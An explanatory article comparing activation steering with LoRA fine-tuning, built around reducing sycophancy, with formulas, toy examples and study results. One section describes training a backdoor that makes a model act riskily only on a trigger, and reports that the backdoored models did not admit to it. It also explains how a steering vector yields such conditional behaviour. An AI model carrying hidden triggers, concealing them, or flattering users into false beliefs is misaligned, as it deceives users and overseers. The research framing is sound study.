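# Activation steering and LoRA fine-tuning compared as ways to change a language model's behaviour

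## The two methods and the questions a comparison asks

Activation steering and LoRA fine-tuning are two ways to change how a language model behaves after its developer has finished training it. Activation steering alters the numbers the model computes while it runs and leaves its weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights on example responses and adds their effect to that of the original weights, which stay frozen. Both methods need access to a model's internals, so most research comparing them uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. These are usually fairly small, with about 2 to 14 billion parameters.

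A developer might, for example, want to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which a user writes that he believes 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, and the model replies that he is brilliant and that 18 − 12 = 5. Here sycophancy is the target behaviour, the one behaviour that the intervention should change.

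### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of its next-token probabilities, so anything that changes those probabilities also changes which responses are likely.

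Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which handles each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back:

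h ← h + Attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

(The formulas leave out a normalisation step before each part.) This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and as a channel that passes information between layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this, because a vector added at layer 13 becomes part of the input to the layers above. Through attention, it also affects later tokens.

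The numbers in the stream are activations. They differ with every input, whereas the weights are the same for all inputs.

### Activation steering, step by step

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Applied to sycophancy, it goes like this:

1. Collect contrasting examples. Panickssery and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic option, and made two copies of each. One copy ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer, the other with the letter of its opposite.
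2. Run the model on every copy and record the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Average the recorded vectors over the sycophantic copies, average them over the others, and subtract. The result is the steering vector v:

   v = mean(h on positive examples) − mean(h on negative examples)

4. While the model generates text, add a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer:

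   h' = h + αv

The two copies of a question differ in a single letter, so most of what the model computes about the question cancels in the subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while other implementations add it at all positions.

This way of computing v is the difference of means, and it gives an extracted vector, which requires no training. Im and Li prefer the mean to other summaries of the same data because it minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared distance left between each positive activation h₊ and its negative partner h₋ after v is added to h₋. The minimising v is the mean of h₊ − h₋, which for paired data equals the difference of means. This result concerns only the match between activations, so it does not guarantee that v produces the best change in the text, and v can still fit outliers poorly. Other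 methods use the first principal component of the differences (the direction along which they vary most) or the weights of a classifier that separates the two sets. One can also fit v by gradient descent, which gives a trained vector.

The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention, and its sign depends on the order in which the two means are subtracted. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, build a CAA vector that points toward sycophancy and use a negative α to reduce it. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, subtracts the "agree" mean from the "disagree" mean, so a positive α reduces agreement. The size of α is also hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies. Buchan adds the raw difference vector and tries values up to 4. Kelkar and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1 and try values up to 5,000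 on Gemma 2 27B and 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller at the chosen layer.

### LoRA, step by step

LoRA is usually a way of doing supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that is, training on example responses by maximising their probability. For the sycophancy case the examples might be prompts in which a user asserts something false, each with a response that politely corrects it. For a prompt x and a response y, training raises

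Σ log P(yₜ | x, the earlier tokens of y)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The prompt serves only as context. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model to raise this sum. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted something cheaper. They were working at Microsoft with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and a separate full copy for each task was hard to afford. Their hypothesis was that the change a task requires in a weight matrix has low rank, meaning that a product of two thin matrices can express it.

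1. Freeze the weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns.
2. Put two small matrices next to it: A with r rows and k columns, and B with d rows and r columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The layer now computes with

   W' = W + (α/r)BA

3. Train only A and B on the example responses. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at the outset and the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged.
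4. Save A and B to a file. This is the LoRA adapter. To use it later, load the original model and then load the adapter on top of it.

In principle any weight matrix in the model can have such a pair, but Hu and colleagues used them only on the attention matrices. After training, one can keep the adapter separate or merge it by storing W' in place of W. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting the same product recovers W. A rank-4 adapter on two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

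The letter α means different things in the two formulas. In h' = h + αv, it is the steering coefficient, which one sets after building the vector and can change or flip in sign from one run to the next. In (α/r)BA, it is a constant that one fixes before training. Hu and colleagues note that, with the common optimiser Adam, tuning this constant is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step), so they set it to the first r they tried. A larger LoRA α does not by itself mean a stronger final effect, since A and B adapt to it during training. The closer counterpart of the steering coefficient is the scale one can apply to a finished adapter. One can also vary an adapter's strength by changing the amount of training.

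The two interventions also differ in size. In a model of width 4,096, a steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an adapter's parameter count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. A rank-8 adapter on one square matrix therefore has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, which is sixteen times as many as the vector but only 1/256 of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Adapters normally modify many matrices at once. With two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is about 4.2 million numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as in the single vector. The interventions also differ in form, because the steering term αv is the same for any text, while the adapter's contribution depends on the input that BA multiplies.

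### Where the methods came from, and why prompting joins them

LoRA dates from June 2021 and was developed to make it practical to store many versions of one large model. Steering grew out of research on what activations represent. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to push a model's activations toward a chosen attribute, and in 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector without optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, takes one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other. It then multiplies the difference by an "injection coefficient" and adds the result to the model's activations on a new prompt. CAA followed in December 2023 (later papers usually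 cite its 2024 version). It uses hundreds of pairs instead of one and averages over them to reduce noise in the vector.

Comparisons of the two methods usually include prompting as a third. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they modify: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning the weights, and steering the activations. Prompting is the obvious method to try first because it needs neither training nor access to the model's internals. A developer can write "do not agree with the user unless the user is right" into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) included prompting and fine-tuning as baselines in *AXBENCH*, their benchmark for steering methods, because developers already use both widely. If a one-sentence instruction works equally well, a vector or an adapter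 needs some other advantage to justify the extra work. Either may be more reliable, since a prompt's effect can vary with its exact wording and users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions.

### Four questions about a less sycophantic model

Suppose the developer now has a vector and an adapter, both built to make the same model less sycophantic. To choose between them, the developer has to ask how large the intended effect of each is, how specific that effect is, what drawbacks come with it, and whether it carries over to other data and other layers.

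Even the size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Kelkar and colleagues give the model a question in which the user states an opinion, offer two answers, and compute

log p(sycophantic answer) − log p(honest answer)

before and after steering. A fall means less sycophancy. They show every question with the answers in both orders, because one of their models has a strong preference for option A whatever it stands for. A measure like this is exact and cheap, but people who use a model read sentences. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they displayed. One of their test prompts proposes eating only dessert at every meal.

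Specificity is the degree to which only the target behaviour changes, and only in the contexts where the developer wants the change. A large reduction in sycophancy isn't useful if the model then disagrees with everybody. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes this risk of over-correction, in which a model becomes needlessly adversarial and refuses to acknowledge valid opinions. Vennemeyer and colleagues draw the distinctions needed to test specificity. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the truth. Agreement (y = c) is sycophantic when the claim is false (c ≠ y*) and genuine when it is true (c = y*). Flattery ("You are brilliant") is separate and can accompany either. The researchers count a case only if the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question, since otherwise a wrong answer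 might come from ignorance.

A specific intervention would reduce sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement unchanged. A difference of means may not do this automatically because, as Buchan points out, a vector computed from agreeing and disagreeing responses contains some general component of agreement by construction. Buchan's test gives the model both sides of each topic, for example a user who thinks the Earth is flat and another who thinks it is round. Steering might reduce only deference to the user, all agreement equally, or both kinds of agreement by different amounts. The flat-Earth prompt alone cannot distinguish these cases, because if the model already rejects the claim, there is no agreement for steering to reduce.

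Side effects are unintended changes in a model's general quality, which covers fluency, instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests. If the less sycophantic model repeats one phrase over and over or gets worse at arithmetic, that is a side effect, whereas if it starts to deny that the Earth is round, the intervention lacks specificity. Some researchers draw the line elsewhere. Ostermann and colleagues, for instance, count the preservation of general capabilities as part of specificity. Keeping the two apart is useful because specificity is tested with contrasting prompts close to the target behaviour, and side effects with general benchmarks. Some scores combine the intended effect with side effects. Wu and colleagues have a language model grade each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are the presence of the intended concept, relevance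 to the instruction and fluency, and then take the harmonic mean. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any criterion makes the whole score 0, so an unreadable response scores 0 even if it expresses the concept and is relevant to the instruction.

Users will write differently from the developer's examples, so the origin of those examples also matters. Data origin covers the dataset the examples belong to, the person or model that wrote them, their format and language, and whether the model was trained on them. Kelkar and colleagues extract their CAA vector from survey questions on language-technology research and politics and test it on questions about philosophy, which changes the dataset but keeps the two-option format. A test on free-form conversation would change both. Authorship can matter even within one training set. In *AXBENCH*, GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples and the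 model under study writes the negative ones, so the difference between the two means may reflect the difference between the writers as well as the intended concept.

Researchers normally add a steering vector at the layer they extracted it from, and LoRA trains each pair of matrices A and B for one particular weight matrix. Because the residual stream has the same width at every layer, a layer-13 vector can also be added at layer 20, but layer 20 may represent agreement along a different direction.

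## When a LoRA adapter and a steering vector do the same thing

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which compute Wx + b from an input vector x. W is the weight matrix, and b is the bias, a fixed vector that many recent models leave out (so b = 0). Steering and LoRA both change this output, so we can write them in the same notation and compare what each adds.

### A vector is a bias, and a projection is a rank-1 update

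Steering adds αv to the layer's output:

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with a different bias. Adding a vector at every token position is therefore equivalent to editing one bias, and a developer could save the edited model and run it without steering code. If the vector is added to the residual stream at the end of a layer, the bias to edit is that of the MLP's last matrix, because in most models that matrix's output is added directly to the stream. Since αv does not depend on x, it shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Adding the vector only after the user's prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues do, corresponds to a bias that a rule outside the model switches on at certain positions.

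One can also steer by removing a direction instead of adding one. Let u be a vector of length 1 and y = Wx the layer's output without the bias. The part of y that lies along u is u(uᵀy), and subtracting it gives

y − u(uᵀy) = Wx − u(uᵀW)x = (W − u(uᵀW))x

Because u is a column and uᵀW is a row, their product has rank 1. Projecting u out of Wx is therefore a rank-1 change to W, which a LoRA adapter with r = 1 can represent exactly by setting B = −u and A = uᵀW. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper analyse a more general method, ReFT, which trains a low-rank edit of the MLP's output. They show that the edit acts like a change to the MLP's last matrix plus a constant vector. With one direction and the other trained terms set to zero, their formula reduces to the projection above. Removing u from the residual stream altogether takes more changes, because any matrix that writes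 to the stream, including the token embeddings, could add it back.

The projection subtracts an amount proportional to how much of u the output contains, so it depends on the input, as LoRA updates generally do.

### An adapter that acts on one input and not on another

For an input x, a LoRA adapter adds BAx to the output, with the constant α/r folded into B. When r = 1, A is a single row and B is a single column, so Ax is a number and the adapter adds B multiplied by that number. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

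A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose the input is (1, 0) when the user's claim is false and (0, 1) when it is true, and the second number in the output stands for disagreement. The original matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the output is (1, 0) in both cases and the model never disagrees.

| Layer | False claim, x = (1, 0) | True claim, x = (0, 1) |
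|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| With the vector v = (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| With the adapter A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| With the adapter A = (1, 1), B = (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The vector raises disagreement for both claims, while the adapter with A = (1, 0) raises it only for the false one, which is what a developer trying to reduce sycophancy would want. The adapter with A = (1, 1) gives Ax = 1 for both inputs, so it has the same effect as the vector. In general, a rank-1 adapter is equivalent to a steering vector on any set of inputs for which Ax is the same.

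Whether training arrives at (1, 0) or (1, 1) depends on the examples. If every training prompt contains a false claim, both adapters fit the data equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the selective one. A selective adapter also requires the layer's input to differ between prompts with and without a false claim, because no choice of A can distinguish identical inputs. Even a selective adapter is linear, so the size and direction of its push vary with the input. An input of (0.5, 0.5) would get half the push, and (−1, 0) would get a push in the opposite direction.

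### What trained adapters turn out to add

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined real adapters to see how much of this flexibility they use. Out-of-context reasoning is a fine-tuned model's use of facts that its training examples only imply. The researchers took four such tasks from earlier work and ran them on Gemma 3 12B:

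- In Locations, the model trains on distances and directions between a codenamed city ("City 12345") and other cities. The test asks for the city's real name and for facts about it.
- In Functions, it trains on inputs and outputs of a codenamed Python function, and the test asks for a description of the function.
- In Risky/Safe Behavior, it trains to pick the risky option every time (or the safe one), with no labels to say which is which. The test is whether the model then describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious.
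- In Risk Backdoor, it trains to act riskily only when a trigger is present in the prompt, and the test asks whether it has a backdoor.

They trained rank-64 adapters on the MLPs, either in all layers or on the last MLP matrix of a single layer. A single layer was often enough, although the best one differed by task. For risky and safe behaviour, single-layer adapters at about layers 20 to 30 did as well as the all-layer version, and performance peaked near layer 22. The best layer was 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo. On Functions and Locations, the all-layer adapters almost completely failed the test, while the single-layer ones had some success. The researchers think this is probably because the smaller adapters overfit less.

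They then recorded the vector that the best single-layer adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of two passages, one from the training data and one about the battle of Trafalgar, a subject unrelated to any of the tasks. They computed the cosine similarity for each of the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1.

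A rank-64 adapter can combine 64 independent directions, but the cosine similarities show that these adapters used practically one, as if they had rank 1. This doesn't show that they acted as constant vectors, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking its absolute value hides the sign. The adapters could still have added a large vector in one context, a small one in another and a reversed one in a third.

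Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by training steering vectors from scratch on the same tasks. They started from a random vector of length 1 and fitted it by gradient descent. On the three non-backdoor tasks, the trained vectors matched or beat the LoRA adapters. For Functions and Locations, however, their code added the vector only at the codename's tokens, a restriction that an adapter running on every token would have to learn from the data.

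Two vectors trained on Functions with different random seeds had low cosine similarity. Subtracting the activation for the codename from the activation for the real concept gave a vector that also worked well in early layers, but it pointed in a very different direction from the trained vectors. Several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a low cosine similarity between a vector and an adapter's output isn't evidence that they do different things.

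### Conditional behaviour from an unconditional vector

A steering vector matched LoRA on the backdoor task, in which the model has to act riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely when it doesn't. Both reached an accuracy of about 1.0 on new prompts of the kind used in training. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was there.

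The likely explanation lies in attention. To determine how much one token draws on an earlier one, the attention part multiplies a query vector q, computed from the later token, by a key vector k, computed from the earlier one. If steering shifts the query by δ, the product becomes

(q + δ)ᵀk = qᵀk + δᵀk

The shift δ is the same for every prompt, but the extra term δᵀk depends on which keys are in the prompt. If δ aligns with the trigger's key, the last token attends more to the trigger when it is present, and little changes when it is absent. The evidence for this is preliminary. When the researchers restored the unsteered model's queries at the last token in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. The table above is correct for one linear layer, but later layers can turn a constant shift into conditional behaviour.

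Neither the LoRA adapter nor the steering vector passed the actual test of this task. Models that had learned the backdoor did not report having one, and they were less accurate on the test than the original model. The result therefore doesn't show an adapter generalising where a vector cannot.

### One formula and two curves

In 2026 several groups turned these correspondences into more general theory. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write every intervention on a linear layer as

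output = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. They call this a dynamic weight update induced by a control signal: the weights that the model effectively uses shift by an amount that the user sets while the model runs.

| Intervention | What it adds to the output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | mΔb | d |
| LoRA adapter | mBAx | r(d + k) |
| Fine-tuning of the whole layer | m(ΔWx + Δb) | dk + d |

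(As before, W has d rows and k columns.) The formula is only bookkeeping and doesn't predict how a model will behave. For that, Xu and colleagues measure two quantities while they vary m. They take a query and two matched answers, one that expresses the target concept (A₊) and one that expresses its opposite (A₋), such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. Preference is the model's leaning between the two:

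preference = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)

This is the same kind of difference that Kelkar and colleagues compute for sycophantic and honest answers. Utility is meant to capture whether the model still does the task at all, and it compares the two answers together with everything else the model might write:

utility = log [ (P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋)) ]

Suppose the probabilities are 0.02 for the positive review and 0.06 for the negative one (far higher than for real sentences, but easier to follow). Preference is then −1.10 and utility is −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.01, preference rises to +1.10 and utility falls to −3.18. The model is now more likely to write the positive review than the negative one, but the combined probability of the two has fallen from 0.08 to 0.04.

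This definition of utility is convenient but somewhat crude. It assumes that preference and utility are independent for a given query, and it counts only two answers as valid. A model that switches to a third, equally good review therefore loses utility by this measure.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with data on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from *AXBENCH*. Preference and utility varied with m in much the same way for vectors, adapters and direct weight changes. Preference grew roughly linearly near m = 0 and flattened further out. Utility was highest close to m = 0 and fell as m moved away from it in either direction.

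To explain the shape, Xu and colleagues suppose that a model's normal activations occupy a limited region, which they call the activation manifold, and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. A factor D(m) between 0 and 1 describes how well the later layers still cope:

preference = (am + c) · D(m) + e

utility = f · D(m) + g

The constant a is large when the intervention points along the direction that encodes the preference. Utility has no such term because the intervention is assumed to barely point along the direction for utility, so utility changes only through D. The formulas fit the measurements closely, with R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings and 0.83 in the worst. But D has three constants for positive m and three more for negative m, so the preference curve has nine in all. With that many constants, a close fit is good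 evidence for the shape of the curve but much weaker evidence for the manifold.

A model with an adapter may show more of the target behaviour and produce worse text than one with a vector simply because it is further along a similar curve. The choice of training loss is also separate from the choice between a vector and an adapter. Xu and colleagues use their analysis to design a loss called SPLIT, which widens the gap between the two answers up to a margin while keeping both probable, and they use it to train vectors, adapters and whole layers.

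### Why the end of a block is the best place to intervene

A block here means one full layer of the model, attention and MLP together. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask at which point in a block a change to the activations can best imitate a change to the weights. In most current models the MLP computes

z = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), then MLP(h) = W_d z

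where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Fine-tuning can change all three matrices. For small changes, the shift in the MLP's output is approximately

(ΔW_d)z + W_d(Δz)

The second part comes from the changes to W_g and W_u. Steering before the MLP can imitate some of this part, because it alters h, which alters z. It has no counterpart to the first part, which comes from the change to W_d. Steering after the MLP can produce both parts because it acts directly on the output.

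An adapter on the MLP's output still misses what bypasses the MLP. The block's output is the sum of the MLP's output and the stream that entered the MLP, and in a Llama model the MLP's share was only 40–70% of the total magnitude, depending on the layer. An adapter at the end of the block acts on the whole sum, including what attention contributed. In an extreme case given by Adila and Cooper, W_d is zero, so the MLP outputs zero for every input and an adapter that receives only this output can add only a fixed vector. An adapter at the end of the block still receives the rest of the stream.

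The argument applies to adapters that depend on their input. The main method of Adila and colleagues is such an adapter. It adds W₂φ(W₁h) to the stream after every block, where W₁ and W₂ are as small as LoRA's matrices and φ can be left out. In most models, adding a constant vector v at the end of the MLP has the same effect as adding it at the end of the block, because h + (MLP(h) + v) = (h + MLP(h)) + v. Adila and colleagues also tested a version with a single constant vector per layer. On models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this version scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 points below for the main method.

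Even an input-dependent adapter at the end of the block cannot reproduce every weight change, and some functions can't be produced by either method alone. Adila and colleagues show this with a block that outputs x + F(x), where x is a single number and F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the last matrix can change the weight on F(x) but not on x, while linear steering can only scale the sum. Neither can produce the absolute value of x, which equals 2F(x) − x. At x = −1, the fine-tuned block always outputs −1, because F(x) is 0 and the x term is fixed. The original block outputs 2 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, and steering multiplies both by the same number, so the results never have the same sign. Using both methods together can produce the function. In practice, weight and activation adapters trained together tend to learn the same directions. The researchers had to force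 these directions to be perpendicular to get much of the benefit of combining the adapters, and that benefit was usually small.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics applies only to small changes. Steering coefficients that visibly alter a model's behaviour may well be too large for the mathematics to apply.

### Turning an adapter into a vector

If an adapter mostly adds one direction, it should be possible to extract that direction and use it alone. Wang and colleagues extracted it in two ways, by taking the first principal component of the 20 vectors that the adapter added to a prompt, and by rescaling those vectors to length 1 and averaging them. They set the length of each result to the adapter's average push along that direction. On Functions, the extracted vectors matched the adapter's performance in early layers but varied more from run to run and generalised less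 well. Some were interpretable. In the model's output vocabulary, the tokens closest to the "safe" adapter's vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Japanese, but those closest to the Tokyo vector were only unrelated fragments.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive the vector from calculus. They multiply the adapter by a number s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one, and ask how the residual stream at a chosen layer changes as s starts to rise from 0:

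h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

The derivative ∂h/∂s is a vector that can be added to the residual stream, but it differs between prompts. Kunda and colleagues therefore average it over many prompts, which gives the constant vector with the smallest mean squared error.

Two errors remain. First, the adapter's effect may not grow linearly with s. The researchers bound this error by the curvature (the second derivatives) times s². Second, the derivative may vary between prompts. In the two-dimensional example, the selective adapter adds (0, 2) for a false claim and (0, 0) for a true one, so the averaged vector, (0, 1), pushes too weakly on false claims and needlessly on true ones.

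Kunda and colleagues trained adapters on models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for three styles: answering through an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and using archaic language. A classifier then checked whether each output had the intended styles, alone or in combination. The extracted vectors produced the intended styles in 42.6% of cases on average, or 46.4% when the adapters were merged by a method that also reduces the curvature. CAA vectors reached 27.4%. The adapters themselves, merged by the same two procedures, reached 78.2% and 79.9%.

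That gap has more than one cause, since the vectors acted at a single layer and the adapters at all of them. It also varied widely between features. With the simpler merging procedure, the vectors reached 63.5% for bullet points against 94.3% for the adapters, but only 20.2% against 74.2% for analogies. An analogy has to fit the question, while bullet points suit almost any answer, so adding the same vector every time may work better for bullet points, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

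Averaging can also underestimate what a constant vector can do. Meral and colleagues tested constant vectors on image generators that others had improved through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates samples and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They first used the average difference between the tuned and original models' activations as the vector, which recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement in the score across six image models. They then fitted vectors by gradient descent so that the steered model's output matched the tuned model's, without using the score. The fitted vectors recovered 90.0–96.3%.

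### Where a constant vector falls short

The high recovery rates are surprising because the scores measure things that differ with every prompt, such as spelling out a requested phrase or placing the right objects in a scene, while the vectors were the same for every prompt and every token. The vectors varied only with the block, the stage of image generation and a few other technical settings. One model used 188 vectors, which together had about 1/65 as many parameters as the LoRA adapter they imitated. On two video models, the vectors recovered 89.8% and 111.9% of the improvement. When Meral and colleagues trained the vectors directly by RL, the gains slightly exceeded those of the tuned models.

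As in the backdoor task, the prompt-specific part of the effect depends on attention. When the researchers had the image tokens attend to the unsteered model's representation of the text and left everything else steered, only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering remained. They also found that their procedure imitates the RL adapters better than it imitates a random one. For an adapter with random weights, scaled to change the output by a similar amount, the fitted vectors removed 33–44% of the mismatch, compared with 69–87% for the RL adapters.

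The results were worse for DreamBooth, a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained an adapter on ten images of each and fitted vectors to imitate it. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the adapter's gain in facial similarity. A LoRA adapter with as many parameters as the vectors, fitted in the same way, recovered 81–91%, so the vectors' small size cannot explain the shortfall. The vectors reproduced a person's general look but with a different face, and they missed the details of a toy cat's painted face. After RL, the researchers found that a LoRA adapter of equal size had no reliable advantage over the vectors, and on one video model it did considerably worse.

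They interpret this as a sign that RL mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute, which a constant vector can also do, while learning a new face requires information the original model lacks. However, the DreamBooth models learned from examples instead of scores and also had to learn an unfamiliar subject, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. It lacks a case of supervised fine-tuning on something the model can already do, such as disagreeing politely, which is closest to how LoRA is usually used to change a language model's behaviour.

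## How to make the comparison fair

A developer comparing a steering vector with a LoRA adapter for the same behaviour can often make either one outperform the other by changing how much data, tuning and strength each gets. How much of this to equalise depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing a method for a product can let each one use the data in whatever way suits it. But testing whether adding a constant vector to the activations is inherently weaker than a low-rank weight change requires removing every other difference, which the DreamBooth comparison failed to do.

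### The same examples, used differently

A typical training set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *AXBENCH*, by Wu and colleagues, has 72 of each for every concept. The difference of means uses all 144, but LoRA trains only on the 72 positive ones, because plain supervised fine-tuning can't use examples of responses the model should not give. The same is true of SteerScope, the benchmark in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

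There are several ways to deal with this, and each makes a slightly different comparison. Giving the adapter 144 positive responses equalises the number of examples, but the adapter then gets twice as many examples of the target behaviour as the vector. Another option is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses both halves of each pair by training the model to prefer the positive response to the negative one. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, used both DPO and plain fine-tuning to train adapters that make models express emotions and personality traits. DPO did worse on most of their tests, so using more of the data isn't automatically an advantage. The strictest option is to train the vector with the same loss and examples as the adapter, so that only the form of the intervention differs.

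Activation steering and LoRA fine-tuning can learn different things from the same examples. Yang and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both the positive and negative responses to each instruction, so its style should largely cancel out when steering subtracts the mean activations of one set from those of the other. But fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the positive responses, including DeepSeek's vocabulary and typical length.

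Dataset size also affects the comparison. When Yang and colleagues cut the 144 examples to as few as 6, the difference of means kept a relatively large part of its full effect, while LoRA needed more data to approach its own. A very small dataset therefore puts LoRA at a greater disadvantage, so running the comparison at two or more sizes is worthwhile.

### Equal effort in tuning

Steering requires choosing a layer and strength, and LoRA requires choosing a learning rate, rank and number of training steps. If a researcher searches carefully for one method's settings and uses default values for the other, any difference in their results may be mostly due to the search.

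*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this problem, although it compares LoRA with full fine-tuning rather than with steering. The researchers used a small model of 400 million parameters that labels user prompts as safe or unsafe. They first trained 15 copies with each method at its customary learning rate, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a difference of 2.06 points with a 90% confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.95. They had decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero, and not equivalent only if it lay entirely outside that range. The interval crossed the 2-point limit, so the result was inconclusive.

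They then tried six learning rates per method and scored them on validation data used only for this. Both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate. At the original rate, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best on these data, and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below. At five times the original rate, LoRA fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. With the selected rates, the test scores were 84.45% for LoRA and 84.07% for full fine-tuning. The interval now lay well inside the margin, which changed the verdict from inconclusive to equivalent.

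Using each method's customary learning rate penalised LoRA in this comparison, because LoRA was more sensitive to the rate. The size of the penalty may differ in larger models that generate text. Alderete and colleagues repeated the comparison with tuned rates only on an encoder, a model that reads text without generating any. On the matching text generator they kept the customary rates, and LoRA trailed by about 2.7 points when both methods trained on the label alone. Still, a narrow loss to a steering vector doesn't show that LoRA is the weaker method if its learning rate wasn't tuned.

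A badly chosen layer can put vectors at a disadvantage in the same way. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the best layer for CAA vectors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was 35–52% of the way through three of the models and 63–70% of the way through the fourth, Qwen 2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all single-layer methods in both of their models because other researchers had built some of those methods for that layer. Layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma 2 9B but 77% of the way through Gemma 2 2B, later than any layer Raj selected. In the 2B model, Wu and colleagues found the difference of means weaker at layer 20 than at layer 10. The choice of layer 20 therefore probably put SteerScope's vectors for the 2B model at a disadvantage that its LoRA adapters, which were spread over four layers, did not share.

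Equal effort is hard to define because testing a setting takes much less computation for steering than for LoRA. Raj's search covers more than a hundred combinations of layer and strength for each behaviour without any training, whereas a hundred LoRA settings would need a hundred training runs. A researcher can reasonably give both methods either the same number of settings or the same computing time, as long as the report states which.

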